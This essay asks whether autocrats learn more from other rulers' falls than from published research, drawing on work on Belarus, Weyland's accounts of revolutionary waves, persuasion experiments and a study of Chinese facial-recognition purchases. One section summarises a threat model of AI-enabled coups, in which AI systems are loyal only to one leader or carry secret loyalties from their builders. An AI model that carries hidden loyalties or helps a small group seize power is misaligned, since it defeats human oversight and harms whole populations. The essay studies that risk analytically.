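# How Autocrats Learn: Other Rulers' Falls, Scholarship, and Research on AI-Enabled Entrenchment

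## The claim and what would test it

Authoritarian learning happens when rulers or their staff change how they hold power because of what they have observed in other governments or in their own country's past. Much of the research covers the colour revolutions, mass protests that removed governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005, and the Arab uprisings, which from 2011 brought down rulers in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen. Political scientists have studied what lessons the surviving governments in each region drew from these events and how they shared them.

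Some researchers in a newer field study how a ruler or small group might use artificial intelligence to seize power, or to make its hold on power hard to end, because they want to prevent this. They also worry that their publications could teach the people they fear. In *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 guide for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar warns that efforts to reduce the risk could "directly give power-seeking actors ideas", since they generate and spread information on how a few people might come to control a great deal. This kind of danger, where harm comes from spreading true information, is called an information hazard. Announcing the guide in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar called it an interim overview of a risk on which researchers have no consensus yet.

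One reply to the worry is that rulers learn about power mainly from dramatic events. On this view, other rulers learned what there was to learn from the death of Muammar Qaddafi in Libya, the ouster of Hosni Mubarak in Egypt and the revolutions in Ukraine, and would have done so without any scholarship.

### Two claims in one reply

The reply combines two claims, and one could be true while the other is false. The *events claim* is that rulers learn chiefly from seeing or hearing directly of dramatic events that befall other rulers, such as overthrow or death. The *publications claim* is that openly available scholarship and policy research therefore add little.

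The publications claim does not follow from the events claim. Even if dramatic events supply nine tenths of what a ruler knows about staying in power, the remaining tenth might be trivia, or it might be the one step he was missing. The publications claim could also hold while the events claim fails, because a ruler might learn nearly everything from a friendly neighbour's security service and pay little attention to foreign revolutions or journal articles.

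A researcher's decision about whether to publish should depend on added learning, which is what a ruler learns from a publication beyond what he would have learned without it. Learning something sooner also counts. A ruler who reads this year what he would have worked out for himself in ten years has gained ten years.

### What counts as learning

Hall and Ambrosio's *Authoritarian Learning* (2017) defined the term as authoritarian rulers adopting methods of staying in power "based upon prior successes and failures of other governments", and much later work starts from this definition. Stephen Hall, a political scientist at the University of Bath, later found it too narrow. In his *Introduction* (2023) to a book on Belarus, Moldova, Russia and Ukraine, he added learning from a country's own past. His example is Viktor Yanukovych, who lost his bid for the Ukrainian presidency in the Orange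 Revolution of 2004 and won the office in 2010. Yanukovych thought that former president Leonid Kuchma had let too many rival clans compete and had controlled the state too loosely, so he tightened his grip and cut the other clans off from resources. Those clans then helped to depose him during the Euromaidan, the Kyiv protests of 2013–14. Rulers can therefore learn the wrong lesson, and one who learned a great deal from an event may be weaker for it.

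The definition also covers more than dictatorships. Hall includes Moldova and Ukraine, where no ruler managed to consolidate power, because he is interested in leaders who try. This suits research on AI-enabled entrenchment, where much of the concern is about heads of state and company executives in democracies.

Hall uses "learning" to mean a change in beliefs, skills or procedures. He concedes that he can hardly observe beliefs in the countries he studies, but he can observe skills, when police change their tactics, and procedures, when a parliament passes a new law. So the evidence is mostly changed behaviour, from which scholars infer what a ruler thought.

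### Where a ruler can learn, and what

A ruler can learn from at least five sources, and Belarus illustrates most of them. The first is another ruler's fall. President Alyaksandr Lukashenka and the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević visited each other regularly, and when protesters drove Milošević out in 2000, the crowd in Belgrade shouted "Today Milošević, tomorrow Lukashenka". A ruler can also learn from his own crises. In 2006 the Belarusian authorities let about 10,000 demonstrators gather around a tent city in central Minsk, then had to clear them by force and faced further Western sanctions. When protests came again in 2010, the security forces made arrests quickly and kept the centre clear.

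Rulers also learn through talks with allied services. In 2012 Nikolai Patrushev, the head of Russia's Security Council, flew to Algiers, where the government had contained protests during the Arab uprisings. The official account mentioned only developments in the Middle East, but Hall (2023), in *The Authoritarian International*, a short post on his publisher's blog, describes the trip as fact-finding. A fourth source is commissioned studies, in which a regime's own security service, party school or institute reports on an event. The last is published analysis, which anyone can obtain.

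Learning from events and learning from analysis can overlap. In 2005 the KDB, the Belarusian security service, compiled a dossier on the colour revolutions, mainly Ukraine's Orange Revolution, that also covered earlier protests in Belarus. According to Hall, staff at the Belarusian embassy in Kyiv gathered the information for it, though he relies on interviewees for the detail that they were present among the protesters. The dossier counts as learning both from another ruler's defeat and from analysis. It suggests that the event was not enough for the regime, which wanted a written analysis of what had happened. But the regime's own employees produced that analysis, so it remains unclear whether an outside scholar's account would have added anything. A regime that can produce its own analysis has less need of other people's, unless its analysts draw on published work.

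A ruler can learn three separate things: that a danger exists, what technique to use against it, and how to justify that technique to the public and to other governments. An event may make the danger very clear while showing the ruler almost nothing about technique. In 2006 the Belarusian leadership had the KDB's dossier and six years of hindsight on Milošević's fall, but it still let the tent city go up because it did not know when to clear a square.

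Rulers also copy each other's techniques less easily than they take alarm at events abroad. In May 2005 Uzbek forces massacred protesters in Andijon. Hall cites the journalist Mikhail Zygar's report that this made Uzbekistan's president "a hero" to other post-Soviet leaders, including Vladimir Putin. But most of those leaders lacked the same coercive force, or could not risk the consequences if news got out, and had to look for subtler methods.

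Autocrats can also find justification elsewhere, including in democracies. Russia's 2012 "foreign agents" law requires organisations that receive foreign support to register under that label. By Hall's account, its drafters took the American Foreign Agents Registration Act and made it more restrictive. The American precedent helped them defend the law, whatever it contributed to the content. Hall notes that copying from democracies lets a government present itself as democratic, or at least as modernising.

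These distinctions change what the reply has to show. If dramatic events teach rulers only that they are in danger, rulers could still learn the technique from published analysis. The events claim would then be true but would give researchers little reassurance.

### AI-enabled entrenchment

AI-enabled entrenchment is the use of AI by a ruler or small group to seize power or to make their hold on power hard to end. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They note that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could remove that dependence, and they name three risk factors. Leaders of an institution could replace its staff with AI systems loyal only to them. People who build AI systems could give them secret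 loyalties that outsiders would struggle to detect. A few people could gain exclusive access to AI that outperforms human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion, weapons development and cyber attack. After a successful coup, such systems might keep the new rulers in power indefinitely. All three factors require AI much more capable than what existed in April 2025, when the report appeared.

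Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so no ruler has seen one. The closest lessons from experience are about the danger of disobedient staff. Hall uses the political scientist Steven Solnick's account of the Soviet collapse as a bank run: as the regime weakened, its own personnel stopped following orders, which weakened it further. AI that is loyal to one person would guard against this danger, but at present the technique exists mostly in writing.

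### Evidence for and against each claim

If the events claim is true, rulers should change how they hold power soon after dramatic events elsewhere. The changes should be largest among rulers who most resemble the one who fell, and they should address whatever went wrong in his case. *Authoritarian Learning and Authoritarian Resilience*, a study of the Arab uprisings, relies on this kind of timing to argue that learning did most to shape the response of governments that protest reached later, because they had been able to watch the earlier cases. Evidence would count against the claim if it showed that the changes had begun before the event, that rulers changed just as much after quiet successes as after violent failures, or that staff had taken a ready-made measure from an allied government.

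Timing alone is weak evidence, however. Hall criticises earlier scholarship for assuming that when one authoritarian state does something and three others soon do something similar, they must have learned from it. The University of Birmingham thesis *Can authoritarian regimes learn?* makes roughly this assumption when it treats the similar tactics and institutions of Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine as unlikely to have arisen separately. They might have arisen separately if the four governments faced similar protests with similar police forces and a common Soviet inheritance.

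Shared wording is better evidence of learning. Edward Lemon and Oleg Antonov, whose 2020 study Hall cites, found the same wording in laws on assembly, civil society and political participation in Russia and four Central Asian states. Hall thinks the likely channel was the parliamentary assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States, which harmonises its members' legislation. If so, these states did learn technique, and they learned it through the assembly.

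Counting the known cases will also tend to overstate the share of learning that comes from dramatic events. Hall observes that scholars have studied learning from failure more than learning from success, partly because failure is easier to see. Researchers can date a ruler's death on camera and trace what other rulers did afterwards, but they have no such starting point when a ruler quietly copies a neighbour's working election system.

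The claim about publications gains support if regimes adopted a technique before anyone had published on it, or if their own analysts reached the same conclusions without outside scholarship. It loses support if officials translated, cited or taught a published work and then adopted a measure in the specific form it described. Even then, a citation may mislead, since an official can quote a scholar to justify a decision he has already made.

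An interviewee joked to Hall that "90 per cent of what to do can be found on Google". Hall accepts that there is truth in this but argues that direct talks between governments matter more. The University of Bath's *The Authoritarian International* (2023) repeats that survival strategies take "more than browsing Google". It is also unclear whether the joke refers to news of revolutions or analysis of them, since a search engine returns both.

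The claim about publications depends on what a ruler would have known without them, which nobody can observe directly. A single clear case of a ruler taking a technique from a book would refute the view that publications add nothing, but not the weaker view that they usually add little.

Secrecy makes all of this harder. The *Washington Post*, in a passage relayed by Democracy Digest, called dictatorships "shrouded in secrecy", and rulers who pose as democrats have reason to hide their learning. *Measuring Authoritarian Tendencies in Belarus, Moldova, Russia, and Ukraine* (2023) describes how Hall used interviews and process-tracing, which means following the steps from a suspected cause to an outcome. He admits that mapping the networks through which rulers learn "involves guesswork", and that most learning probably happens where no information can be found.

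A reviewer on the scholarly review site H-Soz-Kult sharply criticized Hall for often arguing from anecdote with the phrase "it is likely that", and doubted that occasions for officials to talk prove that anyone learned anything. The objection is fair, and it applies to much of the literature. A meeting, or a book in a ministry's library, shows only that officials had an opportunity to learn.

Secrecy can also hide learning that leads to no visible change. Bank's *Learning and Policy (Non-)Change under Authoritarianism* examines the sources of learning and the constraints on it in Algeria, Bahrain, Jordan and Syria. A ruler may draw a lesson but lack the money, troops or allies to act on it, and an outside observer would see no sign of it.

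There is even less evidence on publications. Democracy Digest, introducing a piece on Western experts who advise autocrats, noted that "far less is known" about their work for such regimes, and its effects, than about expert advice in wealthy democracies. If outsiders know little about the advisers a regime hires, they will know less about the articles its officials read. The lack of recorded cases of regimes using published analysis is therefore weak support for the publications claim, because a regime's staff could use such work for years without leaving a trace scholars could find.

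## Why a dramatic event might teach more than a report: theory and experiments

Few records exist of what rulers read. But political scientists have a theory of why a dramatic event should impress a ruler more than a report would, and psychologists and economists have tested parts of it in experiments. The theory is mostly the work of Kurt Weyland of the University of Texas at Austin, who studied protesters first and rulers later. In *Making Waves* (2014), he asked why revolts against autocrats spread from country to country, and why they spread faster in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth.

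The fastest wave came in 1848. The French king, Louis Philippe, fell on 24 February, and protests broke out in Baden three days later. They reached Stuttgart on 3 March, Munich on 6 March, Vienna on 13 March, Berlin on 18 March and Copenhagen on 20 March, almost as fast as the news. The wave of democratisation that started in southern Europe in 1974 took more than a decade to spread through Latin America.

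The quick revolts also achieved less. Weyland measured results with Polity scores, which rate how democratic and how autocratic a government is. On average, the European states in the 1848 wave gained about one point, those in the 1916–19 wave gained four, and the South American countries of 1974–90 gained eleven. He admits that Polity has serious problems and marks several individual scores as too high or too low.

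### How a distant overthrow becomes a local alarm

Weyland attributes this pattern to bounded rationality, in which people short of time, information and attention rely on mental shortcuts. One is the availability heuristic, judging something likely because an example comes easily to mind. The sudden overthrow of a king who had seemed secure was easy to recall, so people across Europe gave it more weight than a single case deserved. Another is the representativeness heuristic, judging two situations alike because they share surface features. Protesters in Vienna and Berlin also lived under monarchs, so they concluded they could do what the Parisians had done.

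In Weyland's account, they acted too hastily and overlooked the important difference that rulers in central and eastern Europe still commanded their soldiers. These rulers made concessions at first, then reversed them and used force to restore autocratic rule.

A fast reaction does not prove that people used shortcuts. The fall of a king within days is real information about how weak kings can be, and a perfectly careful observer would also have changed his mind at once. Failure does not prove that the protesters reasoned badly either, since a sensible gamble can lose. Weyland's case therefore depends on evidence of how people were thinking at the time. He uses contemporary documents and eyewitness reports and, for three of the later cases, interviews with leading participants.

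In *The Arab Spring* (2012), he applied the same account to the uprisings of 2011. Many people drew rash conclusions from the fall of Tunisia's dictator and protested in countries where success was much less likely. Arab regimes had kept their societies weakly organised, so there were few trusted leaders to advise caution, and ordinary citizens with little information or political experience had to decide for themselves.

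Both cases concern crowds. They show at most that Tunisians inspired Egyptians or Yemenis to protest, and a president may react to the same news differently from a protester.

Weyland (2019), in *A Theory of Reactionary Waves*, extended the account to the people whom revolutions threaten, focusing on Latin America after the Cuban Revolution of 1959. Leftists across the region took Fidel Castro's success as a sign that they could repeat it. Right-wing groups and elites took it as a sign that the order in their own countries must be fragile too. Weyland also points to asymmetrical loss aversion, which means that people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. The defenders of the existing order therefore outnumbered the challengers and fought more fiercely. They repressed revolutionary movements harshly and imposed dictatorships.

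This is the part of Weyland's work that best supports the events claim, but each step in it concerns danger. Availability makes an overthrow seem likely, representativeness makes it seem likely in the ruler's own country, and loss aversion makes the response harsh. None of them supplies a method. Latin American elites responded mainly with force, which they did not need to learn from Castro. If Weyland is right, a ruler who wants a new technique must still learn it elsewhere.

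The theory that best explains why dramatic events grip rulers also implies that the lessons they draw from them are often wrong. Weyland argues that both revolutionaries and their opponents in Latin America overestimated how easily others could repeat the Cuban Revolution. A ruler who misjudges events in this way could gain a good deal from careful analysis of which threats are real and which measures fit his own country.

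### What reactionaries learned after the panic of 1848

In *Crafting Counterrevolution* (2016), Weyland studies the rulers of 1848 and their allies. He observes that revolution spread across the whole region at once, while counterrevolution advanced country by country. He argues that the two sides came to think differently. During the upsurge, reactionaries shared the protesters' belief that people elsewhere could easily repeat the events in Paris. Afterwards they learned to rely less on mental shortcuts and to fit their plans to the opportunities at home, and so re-established autocratic control step by step. Weyland credits their long experience, open debate and collective deliberation, which let them process information more thoroughly.

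This is hard to reconcile with the view that rulers learn only from dramatic events. The overthrow in Paris got the reactionaries' attention, but it also gave them a mistaken idea of their own position. They regained power through a slower process of discussion, in which they worked out that the idea was mistaken. The upheavals at home were dramatic too, so the reactionaries were still learning from events. But counting those upheavals changes the claim, because it then covers a ruler's own crises as well as other rulers' falls, and it makes debate after the event as important as the event.

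The finding gives less support to the view that publications matter, because a court can have experience and debate without reading any outside scholar. Still, people who deliberate need material to discuss, and that could include a published analysis. If so, timing would matter. A ruler in a panic would probably ignore a long report, but a year later the same report might reach advisers who were weighing options. Scholars who look for learning only in the weeks after an overthrow would miss this.

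Weyland makes a related argument about opposition leaders. By 1917 Europe had mass parties and trade unions, whose leaders had better information and more political experience than ordinary members. The two Russian revolutions of that year set off some immediate unrest elsewhere, but party and union leaders worked to calm the unrest because they thought it foolish to challenge their governments during a total war. The wave of rebellions began only in late 1918 and early 1919, and it achieved more than the wave of 1848.

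But organisation does not always help. In the Latin American case, Weyland found that broad parties with internal discussion stayed closest to an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits, while tight-knit organisations that sought uniformity made the distortions worse. He was describing political organisations, not presidential offices, but the distinction plausibly applies to autocrats too. A ruler who has removed everyone willing to contradict him may keep his first alarmed reading of a foreign revolution. A regime whose factions argue with each other should correct itself sooner and have more use for outside analysis.

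Sheri Berman, a political scientist at Barnard College, accepts much of Weyland's account but doubts that it explains who won. In her review, *Making Democratic Waves* (2016), she points out that the coalitions of 1848 agreed on little beyond their dislike of the existing dictatorships. They split over whether to seek democracy or only a more liberal monarchy, over social reform, and, further east, over how ethnic and religious groups would share power. She thinks better organisation might only have made those fights longer and bloodier. If the revolutionaries' own divisions let the old regimes back in, the counterrevolution's success is weaker evidence that reactionaries had become good at reasoning.

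Berman also notes that the 1917–19 wave produced highly organised extremist movements whose leaders did not weigh alternatives carefully. Weyland partly answers this with his later point about uniformity-seeking organisations. The 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe do not fit the inverse relation between speed and success, since they spread quickly among poorly organised societies and mostly lasted. Weyland attributes their speed to Moscow's withdrawal of support from its client regimes.

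### Learning what happened without learning why

Robert Jervis argued before Weyland that leaders take crude lessons from striking events. His book on the psychology of foreign-policy decisions, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), includes a chapter on how decision-makers learn from history. A reviewer of the new edition for The Cove, an Australian Army website, summarises part of its advice as paying less attention to what happened and more to why. The reviewer lists two errors that follow from ignoring why events happened. Decision-makers may assume that one event caused another because it came first, or they may underrate the circumstances that a past decision-maker did not control and so treat a very different new situation like the old one.

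The protesters of 1848 fit this description. They knew what had happened in Paris, but success elsewhere depended on why it had happened, especially on whether the local ruler could still rely on his troops. Rulers can misread such events too, as Yanukovych did when he concluded that too many competing clans had caused Kuchma's trouble in 2004.

People who witness the same event may also draw opposite lessons from it. Jervis wrote that "different people use the same event to support different policies", according to study notes on the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a secondary source that deserves some caution. For example, one autocrat could see a neighbour fall after shooting at protesters and decide to shoot less, while another decides that the neighbour should have shot sooner.

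Dramatic events stay in leaders' minds for a long time. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, recalls how American and British leaders invoked the "lessons of Munich", the 1938 conference at which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Harry Truman invoked them over Korea, Anthony Eden over Suez and John Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis, three unlike situations spread over more than a decade. Levy asks whether leaders in such cases learn anything from history or merely appeal to it.

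*History, Learning, and International Relations*, an essay on E-IR, a website for scholars and students of world politics, describes how lessons form. An event happens, people try to explain it, and sometimes they draw a lesson that they apply to situations they think are similar. Politicians can draw conclusions themselves, but more often commentators and historians interpret events for them, and this is almost always so when the event is some way in the past. Politicians also cite lessons to sell policies they already wanted.

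This makes the contrast between events and analysis less sharp than assumed in the reply to the worried researchers. "Munich" reached Kennedy with an explanation that politicians and writers had spent more than twenty years shaping. A ruler who hears of a foreign overthrow will likewise hear explanations of it from his own security service, friendly governments, journalists and possibly scholars. When he later says he learned from the event, he may not know or care who supplied the explanation.

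### Vivid messages and anecdotes in experiments

If availability drives learning, vivid information should also change minds more than dull information in controlled experiments. Psychologists usually follow Nisbett and Ross in defining vivid information as emotionally interesting, concrete, rich in imagery, and close to us in time, space or the senses. A fellow ruler's death on camera clearly fits this definition, while a journal article usually does not.

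Experiments have given this idea less support than one would expect. In 1982 the psychologists Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and judged the vividness effect "weak if existent at all". They blamed the mixed results partly on the many imprecise ways experimenters had tried to make messages vivid. Kisielius and Sternthal reported in *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986) that vividness often had no effect on people's attitudes, and that it could make them either more or less favourable.

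In one experiment, people who heard a concrete version of a recorded editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version, and the experimenters suggested that the colourful material had distracted listeners from the argument. In another pair of experiments, participants rated a vivid message as more persuasive, yet their own attitudes changed no more than those of other participants. People may overrate the influence of Qaddafi's fall on other rulers for the same reason, so intuition may be a poor guide to how much those rulers learned from it.

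Later work found more support for vividness. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, described both of those results and then pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Each experiment randomly assigned people to a vivid or a less vivid version of a message, for example a photograph or a scientific diagram, and then measured their attitudes or their intentions to act. The vivid version moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations on average and intentions by 0.39. If scores follow a bell curve, the effect on attitudes means that the average person who saw the vivid message was more persuaded than about 62% of those who saw the other one, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

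The true effect is probably smaller. When Blondé and Girandola removed the outlying studies, the averages fell to 0.17 and 0.22. They also had to leave out experiments that reported a null result without giving the numbers, which pushes the average up. Their test for publication bias, journals' preference for positive results, fell just short of significance, and they concluded that such bias was unlikely. But the plotted results were lopsided in the way publication bias would produce, so a sceptic could reasonably disagree.

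Some of their other comparisons are relevant to rulers. Vividness had larger effects in experiments where participants remembered more of the message, as one would expect from the availability heuristic, although only eight experiments on attitudes measured recall. It also had larger effects for messages on positive topics, such as products for sale, than on negative ones, such as detecting HIV, and a ruler's overthrow is a negative topic for other rulers. However, these comparisons are between experiments that also differed in many other ways, and the difference by topic appeared for attitudes but not for intentions.

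Vividness experiments mostly change a message's presentation rather than its content. Choosing between an anecdote and a statistic is a closer parallel to choosing between an event and a study. In a workshop draft written with Saini and Yang, Freling (2014) argued that a rational person should disregard an isolated anecdote that contradicts figures from a larger sample, but that people rarely do. The draft cites Taylor and Thompson's review in support, although they concluded that vividness has little effect. The two claims are compatible if a single case can outweigh numbers even though vivid presentation adds little.

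The same group later found that whether anecdotes or statistics persuade people more depends on the situation. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers that compared the two. Anecdotes persuaded people more when they were emotionally engaged, for instance because the issue involved a severe threat, concerned their health or affected them personally. Statistics persuaded people more when the threat was mild or concerned somebody else. Yang, Saini and Freling (2015), in *How anxiety leads to suboptimal decisions under risky choice situations*, studied whether anxious people rely more on anecdotes even when they have better statistics. As the title indicates, they concluded that anxiety leads to worse choices.

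This is the best experimental support for the events claim. A ruler who watches a similar ruler lose power faces a severe personal threat and is presumably anxious, and under those conditions people lean towards the single story. But an official in charge of, say, internet regulation may feel no such threat, and the same findings suggest that he would give more weight to systematic evidence. Autocrats have many such officials, who decide much of the detail of how a regime keeps power.

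The contrast between anecdotes and statistics also only partly matches the contrast between events and publications. A published analysis can be mostly a story, such as a paper that describes, step by step and with named roles, how a general might seize power with loyal AI systems. If anecdotes persuade threatened people, such a paper might persuade them too, provided someone puts it in front of them. And rulers learn about some events through numbers, such as a count of how many protests ended in a government's fall.

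### What officials do with research findings

A more direct test of the claim that publications add little comes from economists who have given research findings to working officials and watched what they did. The largest of these projects, *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), included two experiments with the leaders of Brazilian municipalities. The researchers worked with the national confederation of municipalities, a nonpartisan body that trains and represents local governments.

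The first experiment involved 764 officials, mainly mayors, from 579 municipalities. Each official estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then offered the results of a randomly chosen real trial and asked the official to bid for them with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average, officials bid the equivalent of about $36. Officials who saw the results moved their estimates towards the trial's finding, and they moved further when the trial had a larger sample. Whether the trial came from a rich or a poor country made no difference. About a quarter of the officials did not change their estimates.

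The second experiment measured whether hearing about research changed what municipalities did. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited about half of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained the letters and described trials in which they had raised payment. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% came. When the researchers surveyed local officials 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the uninvited municipalities were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the likelihood of sending them by 10 percentage points. Because most invited mayors did not attend, the invitation raised it by only about four points.

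A session of under an hour changed what some governments were doing more than a year later, which is hard to reconcile with the view that research adds nothing. Most of the findings presented were already public, and one of the trials dated from 1996, yet about two thirds of the uninvited municipalities were not using the letters. Some probably had good reasons, such as a lack of staff, but Hjort and colleagues conclude that a lack of knowledge at the top does hold back policy. Having a trusted organisation explain a study to a mayor in person evidently has a very different effect from posting it online.

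They also concede that the session may have worked in other ways. It could have reminded mayors that tax collection mattered, or told some of them that the letters existed. A plain recommendation with no research behind it might have done as well. The possibility that some mayors only needed to hear about the letters offers little reassurance about what rulers learn, because if people change policy merely on hearing that a technique exists, a publication can be useful to them without proving anything.

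*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023) compares how government officials, aid-agency staff and researchers interpret new results. Vivalt and Coville recruited participants mainly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, where 162 of 526 eligible attendees completed the survey. Participants assigned probabilities to a programme's possible effects, saw new results, and then assigned probabilities again. The experimenters varied the size and uncertainty of the reported effects.

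The government officials were initially more optimistic and more certain than the researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. All three groups then changed their beliefs more when results were better than expected than when they were worse, and they paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. Vivalt and Coville calculate that these habits could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a person with the same starting beliefs who followed the rules of probability, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. The Brazilian experiment found little sign of the preference for good news, so that preference may depend on the setting.

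If a preference for good news extends to autocratic governments, their officials would more readily absorb a paper claiming that a method of control works than one claiming that it fails. Researchers sometimes hope to offset the risk of describing a technique by also describing its weaknesses. This experiment gives a small reason to doubt that readers would weigh the technique and its weaknesses equally.

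Vivalt and Coville tried to correct such mistakes and report that training in statistics helped, as did encouraging policy professionals to deliberate together. The deliberation result is a modest experimental parallel to Weyland's account of 1848, in which reactionaries who argued among themselves recovered from their early misjudgements.

### From students and mayors to autocrats

None of the participants in these experiments was an autocrat. Students took part in 81% of the experiments in the vividness meta-analysis, and nearly all of the messages concerned health or consumer products. The Brazilian mayors won elections and were trying to collect taxes or educate children. Experimenters cannot make participants fear for their lives, as a ruler may after watching a neighbouring ruler die, so laboratory results could well understate how strongly such a scene affects rulers. But rulers have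 long political experience, and Weyland thinks experienced leaders are less prone to mental shortcuts than ordinary citizens.

The finding that officials with a goal will adopt a tool when somebody shows them that it works probably does carry over to autocrats. The mayors already wanted tax revenue, and an autocrat's desire to stay in power is, if anything, stronger. Most rulers also don't need to read the research themselves. Vivalt and Coville observe that senior policymakers often lack the time to read research and rely on briefings from people like those in their sample. Authoritarian governments have such people too, and the KDB's dossier shows that at least one regime paid them to study foreign revolutions.

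The mayors' case is less like an autocrat's in who supplies the information. The mayors heard about the letters from an organisation that works for them, whereas an autocrat's staff have no such reason to trust a foreign academic who writes about the dangers of autocracy. This matters less for methods the staff can try cheaply and safely, because they can see for themselves whether the method works. When a trial would be expensive or dangerous, they have to rely more on the source, and they are less likely to trust one that opposes them.

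Tax letters are also unusually easy to adopt. Hjort and colleagues chose them partly because they are cheap, and leave open whether information would do as much to spread expensive and complicated policies. Replacing soldiers or officials with AI systems that answer to one person is much harder than sending letters. A ruler who read about the idea would still need engineers, computing power and a way to hide the plan from the people he meant to replace, so he may be unable to carry it out long after he learns of it.

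These experiments also have a gap that different participants would not fill. They compare one message with another, or research with no research. None compares a leader who has seen a real overthrow with one who has only read an analysis of an overthrow, and no researcher could assign governments to the two groups. Studying that difference requires comparing governments that were close to past revolutions with governments that were not.

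## What statistical comparisons of governments show

Comparing many governments has the advantage over studying a single ruler closely that it doesn't require a record of what rulers were thinking. If governments that went through an event then change course more often than similar governments that did not, the event probably contributed. But it is hard to find governments that differ in little besides the event.

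### Telling learning from coincidence

Hall's warning that similar responses need not mean learning also applies to statistical studies. Gunitsky (2014), in *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring*, illustrates this with an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people in the street put up their umbrellas at the same time when a shower starts because they are all getting wet, without needing to copy each other.

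Gunitsky adds that the two processes can mix, since some people open umbrellas because they feel the rain and others because they see umbrellas going up. In 1989 opposition movements in eastern Europe were responding to Moscow withdrawing support from their rulers, but successes in neighbouring countries also encouraged them. A researcher who only counts how many governments change policy after a neighbour's upheaval cannot separate the two processes.

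This makes events abroad especially hard to study. For instance, scholars have asked whether governments repress more when civil conflict breaks out nearby. If they do, they may be taking the neighbour's war as a warning, but they may also be responding to refugees and weapons crossing the border, or to economic trouble that is hurting both countries.

How quickly people react to an upheaval abroad, and how similar that country is to their own, offer a partial test of whether they rely on the mental shortcuts that Weyland describes. Someone who weighs the evidence carefully will wait to see how the upheaval turns out, and will pay most attention to countries like his own. But in early 2011, protests spread to republics and monarchies alike within weeks of the successes in Tunisia and Egypt, before anyone could know where they would lead. Speed is a poorer test for rulers than for protesters,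 since a ruler may act quickly only because crowds are already in his streets.

### Unrest and facial recognition in China

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing places within one country, where local officials answer to the same national leadership and hear much the same foreign news. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the study closest to the concern about AI, uses this approach to examine whether local governments in China buy more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and whether the purchases then reduce unrest.

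They worked with 344 prefectures, the level of government below the province. They measured unrest using GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports by machine, and found 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. They tracked purchases by matching almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 to a list of 7,837 facial-recognition firms, then picking out the contracts that police and other security agencies had signed. In one contract from August 2018, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

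Most of the unrest was far milder than a revolution. About a quarter of the events in an average prefecture were protests. The rest were demands, such as for a policy change, and threats, such as to boycott.

Prefectures with more unrest in one quarter bought more facial-recognition AI in the next. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest went with a rise of about 0.20 standard deviations in security contracts. The standard error was about 0.04, so the true figure plausibly lies between 0.12 and 0.28. In raw numbers, about 18 more events in a quarter went with roughly 0.7 more contracts, against averages of 2.4 events and 1.7 contracts. The standard deviation of unrest is much larger than the average because a few places have most of the unrest.

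The estimate barely changed when Beraja and colleagues controlled for differences in local income, population and government revenue. The timing of purchases also supports their interpretation. Purchases were only slightly higher in the quarters before unrest, rose sharply in the quarter after it, and then fell back.

Some hidden factor might still cause both unrest and police spending, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to look for unrest that happened for reasons unrelated to police plans. Weather alone predicted local unrest poorly, so they combined it with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. Using only the unrest that these conditions predicted, they estimated an effect of 0.38, with a standard error of 0.08.

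That larger figure deserves less weight than the simple comparison because the method splits the data at random and the result depends on the split. When Beraja and colleagues repeated the calculation with 100 random starting points, the median estimate was 0.24. The effect is probably real, but closer to 0.2 than to 0.4.

The police seem to have changed how they work, rather than buying the technology just for show. After unrest, the same agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras, which facial recognition needs. Police departments that had bought the AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs.

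Chinese censorship could also distort the record of unrest. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that counts from Radio Free Asia, which Beijing does not control, are very similar. They also found much the same pattern for protests, demands and threats, although censors presumably treat these differently.

### Did the technology work?

Officials buy AI where they expect trouble, so simply comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would mislead. Beraja and colleagues instead compared prefectures when the weather favoured unrest, and found less unrest in those with more AI. One standard deviation more of accumulated security AI cut the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter.

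This result is weaker than the one on purchases. The basic estimate was −0.23 with a standard error of 0.12, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, though it is significant with a fuller set of controls. The effect was more than twice as large where agencies had also bought cameras, but cameras alone did not reduce unrest. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-security bodies made no clear difference either, which suggests that the effect did not come merely from a more modern local government.

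Beraja and colleagues claim that AI now supplies part of the Chinese state's coercive capacity, not that it is the main reason for China's stability.

### What the officials learned

The purchases show that events at home, even undramatic ones, change what officials do. But they don't show that officials learned a technique from the unrest. China already had national surveillance programmes, such as the Skynet Project and the Peaceful City Project, and firms were already selling facial recognition to police departments. Officials in a quiet prefecture could have bought it too. Unrest seems to have given officials elsewhere a reason to buy it, or perhaps the money and permission, while the technique came from the firms.

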